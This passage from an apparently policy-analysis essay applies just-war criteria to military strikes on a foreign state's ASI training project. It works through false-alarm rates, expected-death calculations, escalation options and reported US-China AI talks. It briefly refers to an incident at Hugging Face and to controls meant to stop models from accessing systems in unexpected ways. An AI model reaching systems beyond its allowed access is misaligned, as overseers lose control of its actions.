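Even a perfect threshold is of little use if the accuser cannot tell whether the host has crossed it. Katzke and Futerman think that an ASI project would probably be too large for a state to keep secret, and that it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This supports the view that intelligence agencies would detect most real projects, but it does not establish how often they would raise a false alarm, which depends on how many innocent sites look suspicious.

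Suppose agencies examine 1,000 suspicious sites, and 5 per cent of them contain a reckless project. The agencies flag 90 per cent of the real projects and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other sites. These figures are illustrative.

- Of the 50 real projects, the agencies flag 45.
- Of the 950 other sites, they flag 95.
- In total they raise 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct.

An alarm is therefore right about 32 per cent of the time (45 divided by 140), even though the agencies correctly judge 90 per cent of real projects and 90 per cent of innocent sites. Innocent sites outnumber real projects 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. An official who hears that the method is "90 per cent accurate" could easily believe that the host is almost certainly guilty.

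The result depends heavily on the starting figure, or prior. If only 1 per cent of sites contain a reckless project, an alarm is right about 8 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent do, it is right about 69 per cent of the time. Governments will disagree about the prior because it reflects their general opinion of the host. A long-standing enemy may start from 20 per cent and an ally from 1 per cent. Even if the two had agreed on the rules beforehand, they could both reason correctly and in good faith from the same satellite images and still reach opposite verdicts.

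If a second source is independent and equally accurate, its agreement raises the probability that a flagged site is a real project from 32 to 81 per cent, and its disagreement lowers it to 5 per cent. Requiring both sources to indicate a real project before using force would spare about 86 of the 95 innocent sites that the first source flagged, but would let four or five of the 45 real projects continue.

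Sources are often less independent than they appear. Two agencies may rely on the same informant, or each may become more confident after reading the other's report. In the hypothetical case, the satellite images and customs records show that the host has a large data centre, but only the informant describes what is happening inside. The accuser therefore has a single source for the danger.

### Reasonable prospects

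One way to apply the reasonable prospects test to the host is to compare the deaths that a strike would prevent, on average, with the deaths it would cause. Assume, again purely for illustration, that:

- the alarm has a 32 per cent chance of being right
- a strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a real project
- a project that goes wrong kills all 8 billion people
- a strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million

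The expected number of deaths from the war is 10 per cent of 500 million, or 50 million. The expected number of lives saved is 0.32 × 0.5 × 8 billion, or 1.28 billion, multiplied by *x*, the chance that a real project causes extinction. The two are equal when

*x* = 50 million / 1.28 billion ≈ 3.9 per cent

A strike therefore passes the test only if *x* is above about 4 per cent. If *x* is 1 per cent, a strike saves 13 million lives on average and takes 50 million, so it fails. If *x* is 10 per cent, it saves 128 million and passes. Both values are within the range of current expert opinion, so the decision to go to war would depend on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

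The calculation also favours the strike by assuming that nobody else would build the same thing if it succeeded. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If there is an even chance that another project would create the same danger anyway, the strike saves half as many lives on average, and the break-even point doubles to about 8 per cent. The host might also rebuild underground, as Iran's attackers feared, and be less willing to admit inspectors.

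Very large stakes make the strength of the evidence almost irrelevant. At a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a strike passes whenever the alarm has more than a 12.5 per cent chance of being right. At a 25 per cent chance of extinction, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, which is the chance that any suspicious site is a reckless project before anyone has investigated it. A government that believed the risk of extinction was higher still could justify bombing any suspicious site without waiting for an alarm. If it also counted future generations, almost any suspicion could be enough.

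Opponents can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite verdict. At a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the strike reduces the overall risk of extinction by 1.6 percentage points (0.32 × 0.5 × 10). If opponents believe the strike adds more than 1.6 points to the risk that a war between nuclear powers ends humanity, they will reject it. The test does little to restrain anyone, because a small change in a guess can reverse the result.

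ICISS, however, asked for a "reasonable chance" of success rather than a favourable average, which supports a more cautious answer. The strike has only a 16 per cent chance of stopping a real project, and there is a 68 per cent chance that the site has no such project, so it is hard to call its chance of success reasonable. Supporters of a strike would point out that people sensibly insure against unlikely disasters, but a strike could kill bystanders, and buying insurance does not. To keep the test useful for AI, governments could require that the danger be more likely than not to be real, however terrible it would be. The first alarm would not meet that requirement, because it puts the probability at only 32 per cent, but a second independent alarm would raise it to 81 per cent.

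### Last resort

Peaceful measures take time, and the accuser may not have much. The deadlines in the MIRI draft give some idea of the fastest procedure its drafters considered workable. They allow a total of six days for an explanation and for opening a site to inspectors, but the Executive Council's deliberations have no deadline. The Security Council took about a month from the first killings in Libya to authorize force, which was fast by its standards.

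Six days could be too long or quite short, depending on what the accuser is waiting for. If each of the host's 10,000 chips performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can achieve in low-precision arithmetic, the host would pass the draft's training limit in about 28 hours. A run a hundred times larger would take nearly four months. Many existing models are above the limit, so there is probably time for a complaint, an inspection and some bargaining before the danger becomes acute, though diplomacy would be too slow if crossing the limit were itself the disaster.

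Nobody would know when that time was about to run out. Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts' median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If the host is close to building such AI, progress could suddenly accelerate, and the accuser could reasonably fear that each week of talks brought the project nearer to completion. The accuser could also falsely claim that this was happening. An exception for urgent cases therefore needs more than the general observation that AI moves fast. It needs evidence about the particular project, such as a record of what its systems can already do.

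The accuser would also need to show that it had offered a reasonable settlement. In civil conflicts, ICISS expected good-faith attempts at compromise before force. For AI, the obvious compromise is that both sides stop. If Katzke and Futerman are right that states will race only when they expect others to, an accuser that keeps training its own AI while demanding that the host shut down has not tried the measure most likely to work. Scher and colleagues add that a coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If the host still refused, the accuser would have much better grounds for believing that peaceful measures had failed.

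### Proportional means

A government that is worried about the host has many options short of bombing it. They are listed here roughly in order of the harm they are likely to do:

1. Ask for an explanation and for inspectors to visit the site.
2. Cut off supplies of new chips and access to rented computing power abroad. The host could go on using the chips it already has.
3. Impose sanctions and visa bans on the companies and officials responsible, and then on the wider economy. Broad sanctions hurt civilians and may take months to work.
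4. Covertly corrupt the training run. This might delay the project without injuring anyone, although malicious software can spread to other systems.
5. Cut the site's power supply. The danger to civilians is smaller if the site has its own power station, as in this case, than if it shares a grid with hospitals.
6. Send troops to seize the chips, which would probably cost lives but would show what the project was doing.
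7. Destroy the building with missiles, killing some of the staff and destroying much of the evidence.
8. Attack chip factories and other data centres, or invade the country.

The proportional means test applies to AI more easily than the other tests. The accuser wants to stop a machine and can often identify which part it needs to disable. The test also remains useful when the stakes are enormous. Even if everyone's life depended on stopping the run, there would be no reason to bomb the building if cutting its power would be enough. However, ICISS also wanted the means to be in proportion to the original provocation, and almost any operation would meet that standard when the provocation is a risk of human extinction.

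The minimum force needed is hard to judge because it changes over time. During training, a power cut or a corrupted file may be enough to stop the project. Once training is complete, the host can copy the model to other sites, so destroying the building may achieve little. The least violent methods therefore work best early, when the evidence is weakest. If the accuser waits until it is sure, it may have only the most destructive options left.

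Limited measures may also make conflict more likely. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival could see a cyberattack or a conventional strike as less likely to provoke full retaliation, and so be more willing to try one. But the host, which would decide how to respond, might not regard the destruction of its most valuable project as limited. The gradual increase in force that ICISS prefers would help, because it gives the host a chance to stop the project after each step, but the host could also use the warning to move its chips.

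### Right intention

The accuser can truthfully say that it wants to stop one training run, not take the host's territory or change its government. ICISS accepted mixed motives, so the accuser would not fail the right intention test simply because it also wanted to protect itself.

Rivals gain commercially and militarily from stopping each other's AI projects, whatever they think about safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that a state should race to build AGI first. A government that holds this view prioritises slowing its competitors without slowing its own development, and bombing a rival's data centre would help it do that. A government that fears AGI and one that wants to own the first AGI could therefore order the same strike and give the same public explanation.

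American policy already combines these purposes. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he supported tighter controls on China's access to chips. Bessent may sincerely believe that American leadership makes everyone safer, but Chinese officials could in equally good faith see the controls as an attempt to keep their country behind, and no one could tell from the policy itself who was right.

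Roth imagined a friendly Iraqi coup to test the coalition's motives in 2003. The accuser's motives can be tested in a similar way, by asking whether it would still want to attack if the host accepted every safeguard the accuser demanded and opened the site to inspectors, but remained ahead in AI. If it would, safety is not its main purpose.

Some actions would be better evidence of the accuser's intentions than any statement. The accuser could stop its own training runs above the same limit and let others verify this. It could hand any chips it seized to neutral custodians instead of using them. It could also act with states that have no AI industry to protect, which would satisfy ICISS's preference for collective action. Even a large alliance of the host's commercial competitors would be much less convincing.

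The host also has reason to suspect the accuser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. This concern applies to the accuser if it has its own AGI project. If it destroyed the host's project without restraining itself, it would remove the danger from that project but make its own domination of others more likely.

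### Right authority

In principle, the Security Council could treat the host's project as a threat to the peace. Its permanent members might find it easier to agree than they did over Syria. The United States and China would both have reason to stop a third state from building a technology that could threaten them. The coalition in the MIRI draft relies on this shared interest.

The leading AI projects are in the United States and China. Each country can veto a UN Security Council resolution against its own projects, and the reasonable prospects test would probably rule out attacking either of them anyway. The rules would therefore apply mainly to countries that are years behind. A reckless project in California or Beijing could be more dangerous than one in those countries, but no state could lawfully use force against it without the permission of the US or Chinese government, except in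 self-defence.

ICISS's answer to the charge of double standards works less well for AI. ICISS argued that being unable to rescue everyone is no reason to rescue no one, and stopping a massacre in a small country does save people even if another continues in a large one. But stopping a reckless AI project in a small country protects nobody in the long run if a larger one elsewhere causes the same catastrophe. Restraint by the two leading countries is therefore necessary for the policy to succeed, as well as a matter of fairness.

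A permanent member could also protect another country's project, as Russia protected Syria's government. China, for example, might dispute the intelligence about a close ally's project or insist on more time for talks. The accuser would then have to decide whether to act without the Security Council's approval, as NATO did over Kosovo, but with weaker evidence and a greater risk of war. It could ask the General Assembly for a recommendation, but would have to persuade two-thirds of the members that a training run endangered them all.

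### Official talks in late 2026

The United States and China would need to agree to any criteria for using force against AI projects, so their official talks are the best indication of how close such an agreement might be. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, the American one referring to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one to an "AI" dialogue. The difference is mainly one of vocabulary, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not specifically artificial superintelligence.

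The governments have not published a threshold for using the incident channel. Triolo told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Because the two governments have not settled when to warn each other, they are far from agreeing on when one of them may attack a data centre.

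Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent listed four aims for the dialogue: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. Shared testing methods would help in the hypothetical case because they could give both governments a common measure of dangerous capabilities. None of the aims includes limiting training or inspecting the other side's projects.

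After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement covers military uses of AI, so it would not apply to a civilian laboratory that trains a dangerous model.

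On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. According to VOA, he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", so an international body with powers of inspection is hard to imagine under his administration. Both governments had promised a separate session of the dialogue in November, but as of early December there appears to be no public record of one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

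### Oversight at home

Domestic oversight matters for right authority because a state that regulates its laboratories gives other states less reason to act against them. It also affects the evidence, since a government that does not know what its companies are doing can hardly assure others that a project is safe.

In the United States, oversight of the leading companies rests largely on a voluntary accord that Trump signed with six of them on 29 September. The White House task force responsible for AI adopted its charter in October, as reported by Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and set the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

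- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies should also announce a process for internal controls that prevent models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls. They will also "aim to have" an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance.

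The access controls directly address the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face. But companies face no penalty under the accord for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). They also choose and pay the auditors who would report on them. An auditor's report could reassure a foreign government only if the government could read it and had some reason to trust the auditor.

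China's 2023 rules on generative AI required security assessments for some services offered to the public, but they did not cover models that a developer kept to itself. They would not have applied to a secret training run like the host's.
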